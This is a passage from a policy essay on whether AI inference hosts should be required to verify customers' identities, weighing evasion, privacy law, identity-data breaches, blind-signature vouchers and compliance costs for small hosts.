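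The low score for investigations may be the more relevant lesson. Banks collect names and send reports to an agency whose job is to read them, and the results are still poor. An identification duty for inference would produce files at hundreds of companies, and unless the government also paid people to use them, they would probably do little beyond supporting bans. Ansari is more hopeful, and concludes from banking that checks are feasible at very large scale when the law is clear about which companies must make them. He adds that the system withstands evasion across borders only because countries coordinate, and nothing comparable exists for inference. A customer who doesn't want to answer an American host's questions can look for a host in a country without the rule.

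### Customers who run the model themselves

Customers can also download the weights and run the model themselves, without a host. Ansari concludes that account checks are then ineffective, and that only controls on the chips could take their place.

The usual reply is that capable models still need expensive hardware. V4 Flash needs at least four H100s, which would cost $17.64 an hour at DigitalOcean's single-chip price, or nearly $13,000 a month. The student's $5 would pay for 17 minutes. So most people who want occasional answers will keep buying tokens, even if they have to show an identity document.

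The reply is weaker for someone who needs the model only briefly for a serious purpose, because they could rent the four chips for an afternoon for less than $100. A foreign customer who did this would have to identify themselves if Commerce ever completed the 2024 proposal, because they would be running the model on rented infrastructure. The two duties would support each other, since a determined customer could avoid a check on only tokens or only servers by switching to the other.

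Neither duty reaches people who own the hardware. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve the size of V4 Flash to about 142 gigabytes, with some loss of quality. That fits in the memory of some high-end desktop computers, though the model would run much more slowly there than on H100s. Ansari also describes networks that split a model among many people's machines, so no participant needs a powerful machine. The hardware needed for a given level of ability also keeps falling. Ansari cites research that the computing required to train a model to a fixed standard drops by about two-thirds a year, and says the cost of inference is falling even faster.

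Some capable attackers nevertheless use other people's models when those are better. Anthropic found a group whose methods match those of Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to Russian intelligence, using Claude against Ukrainian and European governments. A state agency could surely have afforded its own chips to run an open-weight model. It apparently preferred the stronger model, even though Anthropic could watch what it did and eventually shut it out. A company that hosts open-weight models can't offer that advantage, because customers can get the same models elsewhere.

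## What identification would cost in privacy

A cloud company that identifies the people who rent its servers records a name, an address, a payment method and some login times. It normally doesn't know what a customer does with the machine. An inference host, by contrast, has to read its customers' questions to answer them. If it keeps those questions next to a verified name, it has a record of what a particular person wanted to know. Ansari cites earlier work by Bernabei and colleagues for the point that monitoring each query affects users' privacy directly, in a way that monitoring each training run does not.

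Suppose a student spends $5 on tokens and asks about a rash, the side effects of an antidepressant and whether her landlord can evict her. The log is intimate but hard to use against her without her name. A customer record with only her name would show just that she bought some tokens. An employer or a violent former partner could do much more with the log and her name together.

A prompt alone can also lead investigators to a name. The US Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a child exploitation case in which investigators knew a suspect only by an online username. The suspect told an undercover agent that he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. In September 2025, prosecutors obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the user who had sent that prompt. OpenAI could hand over only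 the account details it had, which would have been more reliable if the user's identity had been verified.

A record that links a customer's identity to their prompts can also be wrong about who asked. If a shop owner's software agent answers her customers, a customer's question about pregnancy may appear in the host's log under the owner's name. How much privacy customers lose to an identity check depends heavily on what else the seller stores. OpenRouter, for example, doesn't keep the text of prompts by default, so it has little to link to a customer's identity.

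### Stolen documents

On 31 August 2026, a source told the journalist Brian Krebs about a criminal service selling scans of more than 153 million driver's licences from the United States and Canada. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that his own licence was among them. He searched for friends and relatives with their permission, and the nine he found had all been travelling on or near the date stamped on their scans. Several had rented cars from Hertz, which led him to IDScan.net, a Louisiana company that lists Hertz as a customer. The collection grew by nearly 400,000 licences in a day, which suggests the thieves still had access.

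In a notice dated 4 September, IDScan confirmed a breach. The notice did not give the number of people affected, and the company had told search engines not to index the page, according to *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans* (Smalley, 2026).

Many of these people had probably never heard of IDScan. Inference hosts would probably also use outside companies to check identities, as Anthropic does, so a break-in at one of those companies could expose the customers of many hosts. A customer can replace a stolen password but not a face or a date of birth. A security researcher told Krebs that the scans could endanger people who are hiding from violent partners or living under new identities in witness protection.

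Stolen scans also make document checks less reliable. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition quotes a presidential advisory committee's warning that the market in fake identities would grow to meet attackers' demand. Records can also be exposed without a break-in. *Data leak at digital identity verification provider exposes 1 billion records* (Bîzgă, 2026) describes a database covering 26 countries that anyone could open, which researchers attributed to IDMerit, another identity verification company.

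Companies' willingness to cooperate with the authorities creates another risk. In September 2026, the financial company Revolut told customers that someone pretending to be a government agency had obtained copies of their passports, verification selfies and transaction records. According to International Cyber Digest's *Revolut gave away customers' data* (2026), the request came from an unauthorised account on a real government domain and passed the usual authentication checks. An impostor who fooled an inference host in the same way might get a copy of a customer's passport and a month of her questions to the model.

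### What the government can obtain

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs when American companies may give customers' data to the government. It covers companies that offer the public "computer storage or processing services". Unlike the 2024 proposal's definition of IaaS, it doesn't require that customers can run their own software. The Act therefore probably covers a company that sells only tokens, even though the proposed identification rule would not have.

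Investigators can get a customer's name, address and means of payment with a subpoena, which usually needs no judge's approval, but they generally need a warrant for the contents of communications. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that prompts and answers count as contents, because courts have long treated what people type into search engines and web forms that way. OpenAI's policy is to release users' content only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. xAI's policy is vaguer and also mentions subpoenas.

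The Fourth Amendment may also protect prompts. Under the "third-party doctrine", people lose that protection for information they voluntarily give to a company, and in 1976 the Supreme Court applied this to bank records. The Court narrowed the doctrine on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police had obtained a warrant for the locations of all phones near a robbed credit union, and the Court held that getting this data from Google was a search. It compared the data to emails and documents, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them.

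Suarez and Mieczkowski note in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) that the decision never mentions AI but weakens the argument that users give up their privacy by typing into a company's system. Prompts seem closer to private documents than to bank slips, but the Court ruled only on location data. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, points out that Pennsylvania's highest court had recently found that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches.

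The identity file would probably get much less Fourth Amendment protection than the prompts. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) notes that the old decisions on bank records and dialled telephone numbers are still good law, and a name with a payment method closely resembles a bank record. An identification duty would make hosts collect the kind of information the government can get most easily.

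A "reverse" warrant uses both kinds of record, because investigators start from a prompt and seek the person who wrote it. The Sherlock Holmes warrant sought one person, but a broader one could demand every account used to ask about a certain poison or an abortion drug. If accounts were verified, the provider's response would be a list of names. The number of such warrants can grow quickly. According to the Supreme Court, Google received its first warrant for all phones in an area in 2016, 982 of them in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In *Chatrie*, the Court did not decide when such warrants are lawful. Google moved the location data to users' devices in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer these warrants.

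### The privacy objections to the 2024 proposal

In 2024, the proposal's critics focused on the requirement that providers report foreign AI training to Commerce. Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, objected that providers would have to disclose customer records without legal process. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2024), a civil-liberties group, agreed and asked Commerce to drop the requirement or limit it to companies the Stored Communications Act doesn't cover. The objection looks strong because a regulation can't override a statute. It would not work against a new statute such as the Gottheimer–Moolenaar bill, since Congress can make exceptions to its own laws.

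CDT did not think the duty to collect and keep identity records was illegal under the Act. SIIA argued that one part of this duty, continuously logging customers' IP addresses, would amount to using a "pen register", a device that records whom someone contacts. Using one without a court order is a crime. Exceptions in the pen-register statute weaken this argument, including one for users' consent, which a provider could write into its terms.

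CDT's main worry about the records was that providers would ask Americans for passports, green cards or birth certificates, and that many would keep copies in case of an audit. A driver's licence wouldn't be enough, because foreign visitors can get one too, so it doesn't prove that someone is a US person. CDT wanted the rule to require providers to destroy the documents promptly after checking them. For foreigners, it wanted providers to keep less information, and to keep it for less than the proposed two years.

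The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that providers could recognise foreigners only by identifying everyone, so people would "in effect" need "a license to use the Internet". Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) also describes a threat to free speech online. These objections concerned servers and, at most, services such as virtual private networks. They are stronger for inference, because the provider receives the customer's questions.

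### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to an American host that offers its service to people in Lisbon, and the host needs a legal ground for collecting their data. A legal obligation counts only if it comes from EU law or a member state's law, so an American identification rule would not qualify. The host would probably have to rely on its legitimate interest in preventing abuse, and show that it needs each item it collects and that customers' rights don't outweigh that interest.

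The GDPR also requires companies to keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. CDT considered the proposal's retention rules inconsistent with this because they applied to every foreign customer, regardless of risk. A host that stored prompts with customers' names would find it even harder to comply, since prompts can contain data about health, political opinions and sexual orientation, which the GDPR gives extra protection.

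The technology trade group CCIA (2024) and ten other associations feared that foreign customers would think American providers were collecting their details for the police, and that this would raise tensions over the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. Many companies use the framework to send personal data from Europe to the United States. It depends on the European Commission's finding that the United States protects that data adequately. The EU's highest court struck down the previous arrangement in 2020. The EU's General Court upheld the current framework in September 2025, but that case did not concern an identification duty for cloud or AI companies.

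The conflict seems manageable if the rule is modest. European banks must identify their customers, and the GDPR does not prevent this. A rule that exempted small accounts and let hosts delete documents after checking them would be much easier to defend in Europe than the 2024 text.

### Anonymous speech and reading

American law gives some protection to anonymous speakers and readers. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous election leaflets. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court thought people would hesitate to ask. *Lamont* is probably the better precedent for inference, because someone who has to show a passport before asking a question is in a similar position to the addressee.

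The government would reply that a duty to identify customers regulates a sale, and that the Supreme Court upheld banks' record-keeping duties in 1974. It might add that a chatbot's output isn't speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that such output is speech. Other courts may disagree, and the people who read the output have First Amendment rights of their own.

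In June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a form of online identity check by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. The Texas law in that case requires websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The Court reasoned that states may keep this material from children and that the burden on adults was incidental. It therefore applied "intermediate scrutiny", which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

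*Paxton* established that online identity checks do not always violate the First Amendment. But the decision rests on minors having no right to see the speech in question. A host's customers ask about all kinds of subjects, and most of what they read is lawful at any age. The Texas law also requires proof of age, not a name, and forbids websites to keep the identifying information, whereas an inference rule modelled on banking would require hosts to keep it.

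The rule's chances in court would depend partly on what triggers the check. A check based on how much a customer spends has nothing to do with content, so a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny again. If the government required a check whenever someone asked about bird flu, for example, a court might apply the much stricter test for laws that single out topics.

A foreign customer abroad probably couldn't challenge the identification requirement under the First Amendment, since the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations abroad have no First Amendment rights. An American required to prove she was American would be in a much better position to do so.

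### People who stop asking or cannot sign up

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argues that without privacy protections, people would hold back from using AI to learn, express themselves and seek help. This is plausible, but EFF offers no measurement. The best-known evidence is about Wikipedia rather than AI. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after newspapers revealed the extent of American surveillance in June 2013, even though readers did not have to identify themselves.

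An identity check would probably matter little to a programmer who uses a model to fix code. It would matter more to a civil servant who wants to know how whistleblower law works, or to a gay teenager in a country where homosexuality is a crime. Nobody knows how many people would stop asking a model sensitive questions. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition expected users under repressive governments to be harmed most. They would be foreign persons under the 2024 proposal, so they could not avoid verification.

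Other people would be willing to identify themselves but unable to. The World Bank estimates that around 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Few of them buy tokens today, so the problem is more likely to affect refugees with expired passports and people whose documents the host's software doesn't recognise. About half of Americans have no passport, but under the 2024 proposal those with only a driver's licence might just have had to follow the procedure for foreigners. A rule that required no documents from small customers, like the three-level example above, would avoid most of these exclusions.

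### How much privacy customers have already

Defenders of identification can point out that most paying customers are already identifiable, since investigators can trace a card payment through the bank. A basic check of payment method and telephone number takes away little privacy from a customer who pays by card.

A document check takes away more privacy than collecting payment details does. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, providers collect at most what they need for payment and invoices, and their systems were not built to handle identity documents or live photographs. A card number is also easier to replace after a breach than an identity document. Some customers are anonymous today, such as those who use free allowances or pay in cryptocurrency, and they would lose that anonymity, though they are also among the people an identification duty is meant to reach.

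Hosts could limit the damage by deleting documents after the check and prompts after a few weeks, but they may not always be able to keep a promise to delete. In May 2025, a court hearing the New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and the duty lasted until September. Shorter retention also makes the records less useful to investigators, which is why the 2024 proposal required keeping them for two years.

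A host can also leave the documents with a verification company and keep only an account number and a note that the customer passed. A thief would then have to break into both companies to connect names with prompts. The government can still connect them by serving each company with a demand and matching the account numbers.

### How a blind signature works

Cryptography can remove the matching number. In the early 1980s, the cryptographer David Chaum invented the blind signature, originally for digital cash. It lets someone sign a message without seeing it, much as a notary could sign the outside of an envelope lined with carbon paper and have the signature copied onto the slip inside.

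For an inference host, the scheme could run as follows. (Engineers call the slip a token, but "voucher" avoids confusion with pieces of text.)

1. The customer shows her passport to a checker, such as a bank or a verification company.
2. Her software picks a random number as the voucher and disguises it with a second secret number.
3. The checker signs the disguised voucher and notes that she has received one.
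4. Her software removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original voucher.
5. She gives the voucher and signature to a host, which tests the signature with the checker's public key and records the voucher as used.

A toy example shows why the disguise can be removed. Each step keeps only the remainder after division by 33. The checker signs a number by raising it to a secret power, 7. Anyone can test a signature by raising it to the power 3, because with these numbers the two powers cancel out. The customer picks the voucher 5 and the disguise 2.

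Disguised voucher: 5 × 2³ = 40, remainder 7

Checker's signature: 7⁷ = 823,543, remainder 28

Disguise removed: 28 ÷ 2 = 14

Host's test: 14³ = 2,744, remainder 5

The test gives back the voucher, so the signature is valid. The checker has seen only 7 and 28, and the host only 5 and 14. They can't match their numbers even if they compare files, since a voucher of 10 with the disguise 16 would also have produced 7. Real systems add some further safeguards and use numbers of more than 600 digits, so that nobody can work out the secret power.

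The voucher proves only that the checker approved someone. A checker could use a separate key for each fact a host needs, for instance one for US persons. More complex "anonymous credentials" let a customer prove a single fact from a signed document as often as she likes. They can also give her a different, stable pseudonym at each host.

None of this helps if she pays with a card in her own name. She would have to buy her credit with blind vouchers too, and hide her IP address. Even then, what she writes could identify her.

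### What anonymity costs in traceability

With one voucher per person, a host can still make a ban last, because the banned customer can't get another voucher until the checker issues new ones. The police lose much more, because a host that finds a plan for an attack in its logs has no name to give them, and the checker can offer only a list of everyone who ever received a voucher. People could also sell their vouchers with little fear, since nobody could trace a buyer's misuse back to them.

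One compromise is to encrypt the customer's name in the credential, so that a third party can decrypt it if a court orders it. This makes customers traceable again but creates a key that thieves would want and governments might misuse. Splitting the key between two organisations would reduce the risk, though a convincing forged order might fool both, as one fooled Revolut.

| Where the identity is | What the host knows | Can a ban last? | Can the police get a name from a prompt? |
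|---|---|---|---|
| In the host's own files | Name and prompts | Yes | Yes |
| With a verification company, under an account number | Account number and prompts | Yes | Yes, with demands to both companies |
| With a checker that issues blind vouchers | That someone passed, and the prompts | Until the checker issues new vouchers | Not from the voucher |
| Encrypted inside a credential | A pseudonym and the prompts | Yes | Yes, if the key holder agrees |

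Parts of this technology are already in use. Since 2024, Apple has used single-use credentials based on blind signatures to authorise requests to its Private Cloud Compute servers, which run AI models for iPhone users. In February 2025, the paid search engine Kagi introduced a similar scheme that lets subscribers search without having each query linked to their account. In October 2025, Cloudflare proposed anonymous credentials for limiting how many requests an AI agent can make. In 2024, a group that included researchers from OpenAI and Microsoft proposed "personhood credentials", which would show that an account belongs to a real person without revealing which one.

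Apple's system confirms that a request is authorised, and Kagi's confirms that somebody has paid. The same kind of signature could certify a passport check, though neither system involves a passport. McConvey (2026), in *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web in breach*, sees the IDScan breach as strengthening the case for digital credentials that protect privacy.

Blind vouchers would not have satisfied the 2024 proposal, which required providers to obtain each foreign customer's name and keep it for investigators. They would suit a rule meant mainly to stop banned customers from returning.

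## What identification would cost in competition

Identity checks cost sellers money, which large companies can usually bear more easily than small ones. When BIS proposed the rule in 2024, it estimated a total cost to American providers of between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The high figure is more than 600 times the low one, so the estimate is a poor guide to whether a small inference host could afford a similar duty.

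### What BIS counted

Much of the range comes from uncertainty about who would have to comply. For the low estimate, BIS counted 25 core providers and assumed that a fifth of them already had an adequate identification program. For the high estimate, it added every telecommunications reseller in the country, though it thought most did not sell cloud services. It then estimated the hours each task would take and priced them at $118 an hour for an operations manager and $157 for a lawyer, double the average wages to allow for benefits and overhead.

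| Task | When | Low estimate per company | High estimate per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the rule | Once | $1,806 | $1,806 |
| Writing an identification program | Once | $9,440 | $9,440 |
| Teaching foreign resellers about it | Once, if there are any | $15,730 | $15,730 |
| Updating the program | Every year | $4,872 | $39,624 |
| Certifying it to Commerce | Every year | $1,729 | $3,617 |
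| Handling reports on resellers and AI training | Every year, if there are any | $4,084 | $11,000 |
| Checking new customers | Every year | $3,894 | $38,940 |

A provider without foreign resellers or training reports would therefore spend about $18,000 to $54,000 in the first year before checking any customers. Each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. BIS assumed that a provider would have 100 to 1,000 new accounts to check each year.

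That assumption does not fit companies that sell tokens. OpenRouter has more than 10 million customers and a staff of 90. At 20 minutes per customer, checking them all would take about 1,600 full-time employees a year. The company would have to automate nearly all the checks, but BIS's figures cover only the time of managers and lawyers. They leave out engineers, verification companies' fees and business lost when customers go elsewhere.

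BIS also made an arithmetic error in estimating the government's own cost. It gave a total of $409,200, but its inputs (500 notifications, two officials, ten hours each, $102.30 an hour) multiply to just over $1 million.

BIS lacked the data to put a dollar value on the benefits. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, objected that without better evidence nobody could tell whether the system was worth its cost. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called such requirements costly, ineffective and especially burdensome for small businesses.

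### Fixed costs and small hosts

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought BIS's estimate was far too low. One of its members calculated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up an identification program. That cost is at least 18 times BIS's estimate for the first year. The Coalition did not explain how the member calculated it, and a company that says a proposed rule would hurt it has reason to estimate high. But the member's figure includes the engineering work that BIS left out.

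A company pays most of this cost whether it has a thousand customers or a million. A host with $2 million in annual revenue and a gross margin of 45 percent, the margin that the investment research firm Sacra estimates for Together AI, would have $900,000 left for salaries and everything else after paying for its chips. The first-year costs that BIS estimates would take 2 to 6 percent of that, which is bearable. The Coalition's figure of $1 million would exceed it. To earn $1 million in gross profit from DeepSeek V4 Flash at DigitalOcean's price, the host would have to sell about 8 trillion output tokens, fewer than OpenRouter handles in a day.

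An identification duty would barely affect the leading hosts. Sacra estimates that Fireworks AI, a competitor of Together AI, had reached $800 million in annualized revenue by May 2026, so it takes in $1 million every 11 hours. Dina (2026) reports that Baseten, another such host, raised $1.5 billion at a valuation of up to $13 billion. The duty would be a much bigger obstacle to someone trying to start a company to compete with these hosts.

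Large hosts may have to build a customer identification program anyway. Together AI earns only 30 to 40 percent of its revenue from selling tokens, according to Sacra, and most of the rest from renting out chips. The 2024 proposal would cover the rentals, and the company could then extend its program for those customers to token buyers fairly cheaply. A host that sells only tokens would have to build one from scratch.

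Some sellers may be unable to comply, however much they spend. The Digital Chamber (2024), a trade group for blockchain companies, pointed out that providers in decentralized networks are often small and may have no direct relationship with customers. For example, a person who lends a gaming computer to a network that runs AI models has no direct customer to ask for identification.

### A $5 account and a $500 account

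The second kind of cost rises with the number of customers. Stripe's *The easiest way to verify identities* lists a price of $1.50 for checking an identity document against a selfie, with the first 50 checks free. Didit, a verification company, advertises a full check for 33 cents.

Other companies' prices favour large buyers. iDenfy charges $1.30 per check with a minimum of $325 a month, so a host with 20 new customers a month pays $16.25 for each. A host that needs at least 12,000 checks a year pays 55 cents per check. According to a price comparison by Trust Swiftly, which also sells identity checks, Persona charges at least $250 a month on an annual contract that includes 500 checks. A small host can avoid these minimums by choosing a company that charges per check with no minimum, so this disadvantage is easier to avoid than the fixed cost.

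The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, studied 11 banks and found that in 2018 they spent an average of $15 per new account on checking customers, with a range of $5 to $44. The average is less than half of BIS's $39, although bank staff took about 30 minutes to open a personal account, longer than BIS allowed. Lower wages probably explain the difference, since ordinary branch employees do much of the work.

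The table compares these costs with a host's gross profit in a customer's first month, again at a 45 percent margin. The host earns $2.25 on a $5 account and $225 on a $500 account.

| Check | Cost | Share of profit on $5 | Share of profit on $500 | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didit | $0.33 | 15% | 0.1% | Advertised price |
| Stripe | $1.50 | 67% | 0.7% | Advertised price |
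| Average of 11 banks | $15 | 667% | 7% | Measurement by GAO |
| BIS estimate | $39 | 1,733% | 17% | Assumption about staff time |

Any of these checks is affordable on the $500 account. But on the $5 account, even Stripe's automated check takes two-thirds of the profit, and a manual check would cost several times what the customer brings in. The check is easier to justify if the customer stays. A student who deposits $5 every month for a year brings in $27 of gross profit, and Stripe's $1.50 check is about 6 percent of that. But many people who open an account try a model once and never return, and a free trial brings in nothing.

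Checking a business customer costs more because someone has to find out who owns the business. GAO found that banks needed more than an hour to open a business account. At BIS's rate for an operations manager, an hour costs $118, about half the first month's profit on a $500 account.

The host may lose more from customers who give up than it spends on checks. Losing one $500 customer costs it $225 a month, enough to pay for 150 of Stripe's checks. BSA warned that customers would go elsewhere if they had to wait for verification before using an account, and asked BIS to let them start while the provider finished checking. For most hosts that sell to businesses, whether customers can start right away probably matters more than the price of a check.

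Hosts might respond by dropping customers who are not worth checking. Banks have done this to money transmitters, companies that send money for people who often have no bank account. In GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019), 40 of 86 banks with such customers reported closing at least one money transmitter's account between 2014 and 2016 for reasons related to money laundering. A common explanation was that compliance costs had made these customers unprofitable. An inference host in the same position could end its free trials or raise its minimum deposit from $5 to $50, which would burden students rather than the host.

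### What banks of different sizes spend

Evidence from banking supports the claim that compliance takes a larger share of small companies' spending. The cost of complying with anti-money laundering rules averaged about 2 percent of operating expenses at the three smallest banks in the GAO study and about 0.6 percent at the three largest. The smallest bank spent about $14,000 and the largest about $21 million. GAO studied only 11 banks and did not choose them as a representative sample, so the exact ratio is a poor guide to banks in general.

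Siems (2025), in *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?*, used a much larger sample of 370 to 606 community banks a year from 2015 to 2024. In every year, the smallest quarter of the banks attributed a larger share of their personnel costs to compliance (11 to 15.5 percent) than the largest quarter did (5.6 to 9.6 percent). Small banks also reported a heavier burden in data processing, accounting and consulting, though not consistently in legal costs.

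These figures cover all banking regulation, of which customer identification is a small part. Bankers estimated the shares themselves, and they knew that high numbers might help them argue for lighter rules. This could inflate the figures, but it would explain the gap between small and large banks only if small banks exaggerated more. A Kansas City Fed bulletin repeats the finding but takes it from the same series of surveys, so it isn't independent confirmation.

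SIIA predicted that the 2024 proposal could cost the cloud industry $2.5 billion a year, but the banking data suggest a lower figure. SIIA took an estimate that American banks spent $25 billion on customer identification in 2019, or 5.2 percent of their revenue, and applied the same percentage to IaaS revenue of $48.6 billion. GAO's figures for all anti-money laundering work are much lower, at 0.6 to 2 percent of banks' operating expenses. Applying those percentages to IaaS revenue gives roughly $290 million to $970 million. Even that range is probably too high, because banks' operating expenses are normally smaller than their revenue and their duties go well beyond identification. It is still above BIS's highest estimate.

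The Coalition cited a 2022 survey in which global banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review, and compared this with BIS's figure of $39. The survey came from Fenergo, which sells compliance software, and the reviews took between 31 and 210 days. Reviews of that length must concern complicated corporate customers, so they are very weak evidence of what it would cost to check a programmer who wants to buy $5 of tokens. GAO's figure of $15 is a better guide to that cost.

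The measured costs come from banks, and the prices of automated checks from the companies that sell them. For cloud companies, there are only BIS's assumptions, SIIA's extrapolation and one Coalition member's figure.

### Whether customers would move abroad

BSA, SIIA and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition all argued that the proposal would send customers to foreign competitors, which would not have to identify anyone. The Coalition thought business customers were the most likely to leave, because they would have to disclose who owns them and keep that information up to date. It added that foreign providers would have lower costs and could charge less. SIIA thought attackers would leave too, and that foreign providers might be slower to answer questions from American investigators. In that case, American companies would lose business and the government would know less than before.

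This argument is stronger for tokens than for the rented servers that the commenters had in mind. A company that switches server providers has to transfer data, reinstall software and test everything again. Someone who buys tokens for an open-weight model can often switch to another host of the same model by changing a web address and an access key.

American hosts also lack exclusive access to the best open-weight models. Futurum Group's *Provisioned Throughput Redefines Open Model Inference Economics and Predictability* describes a Together AI service for businesses that runs MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.2, both from Chinese developers. A host in Singapore or Frankfurt can download the same weights, so an American company that has built a product on one of these models does not depend on an American host. The duty could drive away American customers as well as foreign ones, since both would have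 to answer questions.

Even so, customers don't always switch when they could pay less elsewhere. Doubleword charges about a third less than DigitalOcean for V4 Flash, so a customer who spends $500 a month on it at DigitalOcean could save nearly $180 a month by switching. DigitalOcean still finds buyers, some of whom presumably value speed or reliability, or already use the company for other things. Customers who stay despite that saving may also stay if they have to complete a single identity check.

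Many businesses also buy from companies that already know who they are. In a Futurum Group survey of 736 organizations, 63.9 percent used generative AI through platforms run by cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A firm with a contract and a monthly invoice has already given its supplier its name and address. It might object to listing its owners, but it is unlikely to move to an unfamiliar foreign host for that reason alone.

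Foreign hosts would also need enough chips to serve the new customers. Under the remote access rule, most sellers need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. The rule has no such general requirement for shipments to Europe, so European hosts would be better placed to expand.

The customers most likely to leave are probably those who spend little, care a lot about privacy or have something to hide. Losing them would cost American hosts only modest revenue, but the last group includes the people an identification duty is meant to find. This is a guess, because reliable figures on foreign hosts' prices and market share are hard to find, and the predicted loss of customers is the least well supported cost in this debate. Records from a host that introduced identity checks while its competitors did not would be much better evidence than anything in the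 2024 comments.

### How a rule could spare small hosts

A rule can remove most of the cost per customer by exempting small accounts. Under the earlier three-level example, the host would pay for document checks mainly on customers who spend over $500 a month. At that level, Stripe's check costs less than 1 percent of the host's monthly gross profit from the customer.

An exemption for small hosts would also remove the fixed cost, but BIS considered excluding small companies from the 2024 proposal and decided against it because attackers could then use those companies. This would be especially easy with open-weight models, since the smallest host may sell the same model as the largest. Size limits can also discourage growth. Siems cites research showing that banks close to a regulatory threshold grow more slowly than those well above or below it.

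Small hosts could instead share the work of identifying customers, as American resellers could by adopting their supplier's program under the 2024 proposal. The Institute for Security and Technology studied how providers might jointly qualify for an exemption through a consortium. For inference, a router such as OpenRouter could play a similar role, because a host that sold only through it would have one direct customer to identify.

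But that would give routers more power. A small host that couldn't afford its own identification program would have to accept the router's terms, and the router could favour other hosts or raise its fee. Stripe's purchase of OpenRouter would put the router and a leading seller of identity checks under one owner. A competing router might then have to buy checks from Stripe or one of its rivals, while OpenRouter got them at cost. A regulator could reduce this problem by letting hosts accept checks from any approved company, so that customers could keep their verified status when they switched providers.

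Supporters of a duty can also argue that hosts already bear much of the cost. American hosts must avoid serving people under sanctions, and large ones have reason to compare customers' names with the government's lists. But a list search only tests the name a customer typed in, and a sanctioned person who invents a name will pass, so hosts would still have to add the document check. The argument is also weak for small hosts, which are the least likely to have a screening system to build on.

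At present, a host that asks for a passport pays for the check and risks losing the customer to a competitor that asks only for an email address. Customers on a budget already have reason to keep switching hosts, so a host can't count on loyalty to make up for the inconvenience. A rule requiring the same checks of every American host would help careful hosts, because no American competitor could win customers by skipping them. Hosts abroad still could, unless their own governments adopted a similar rule.
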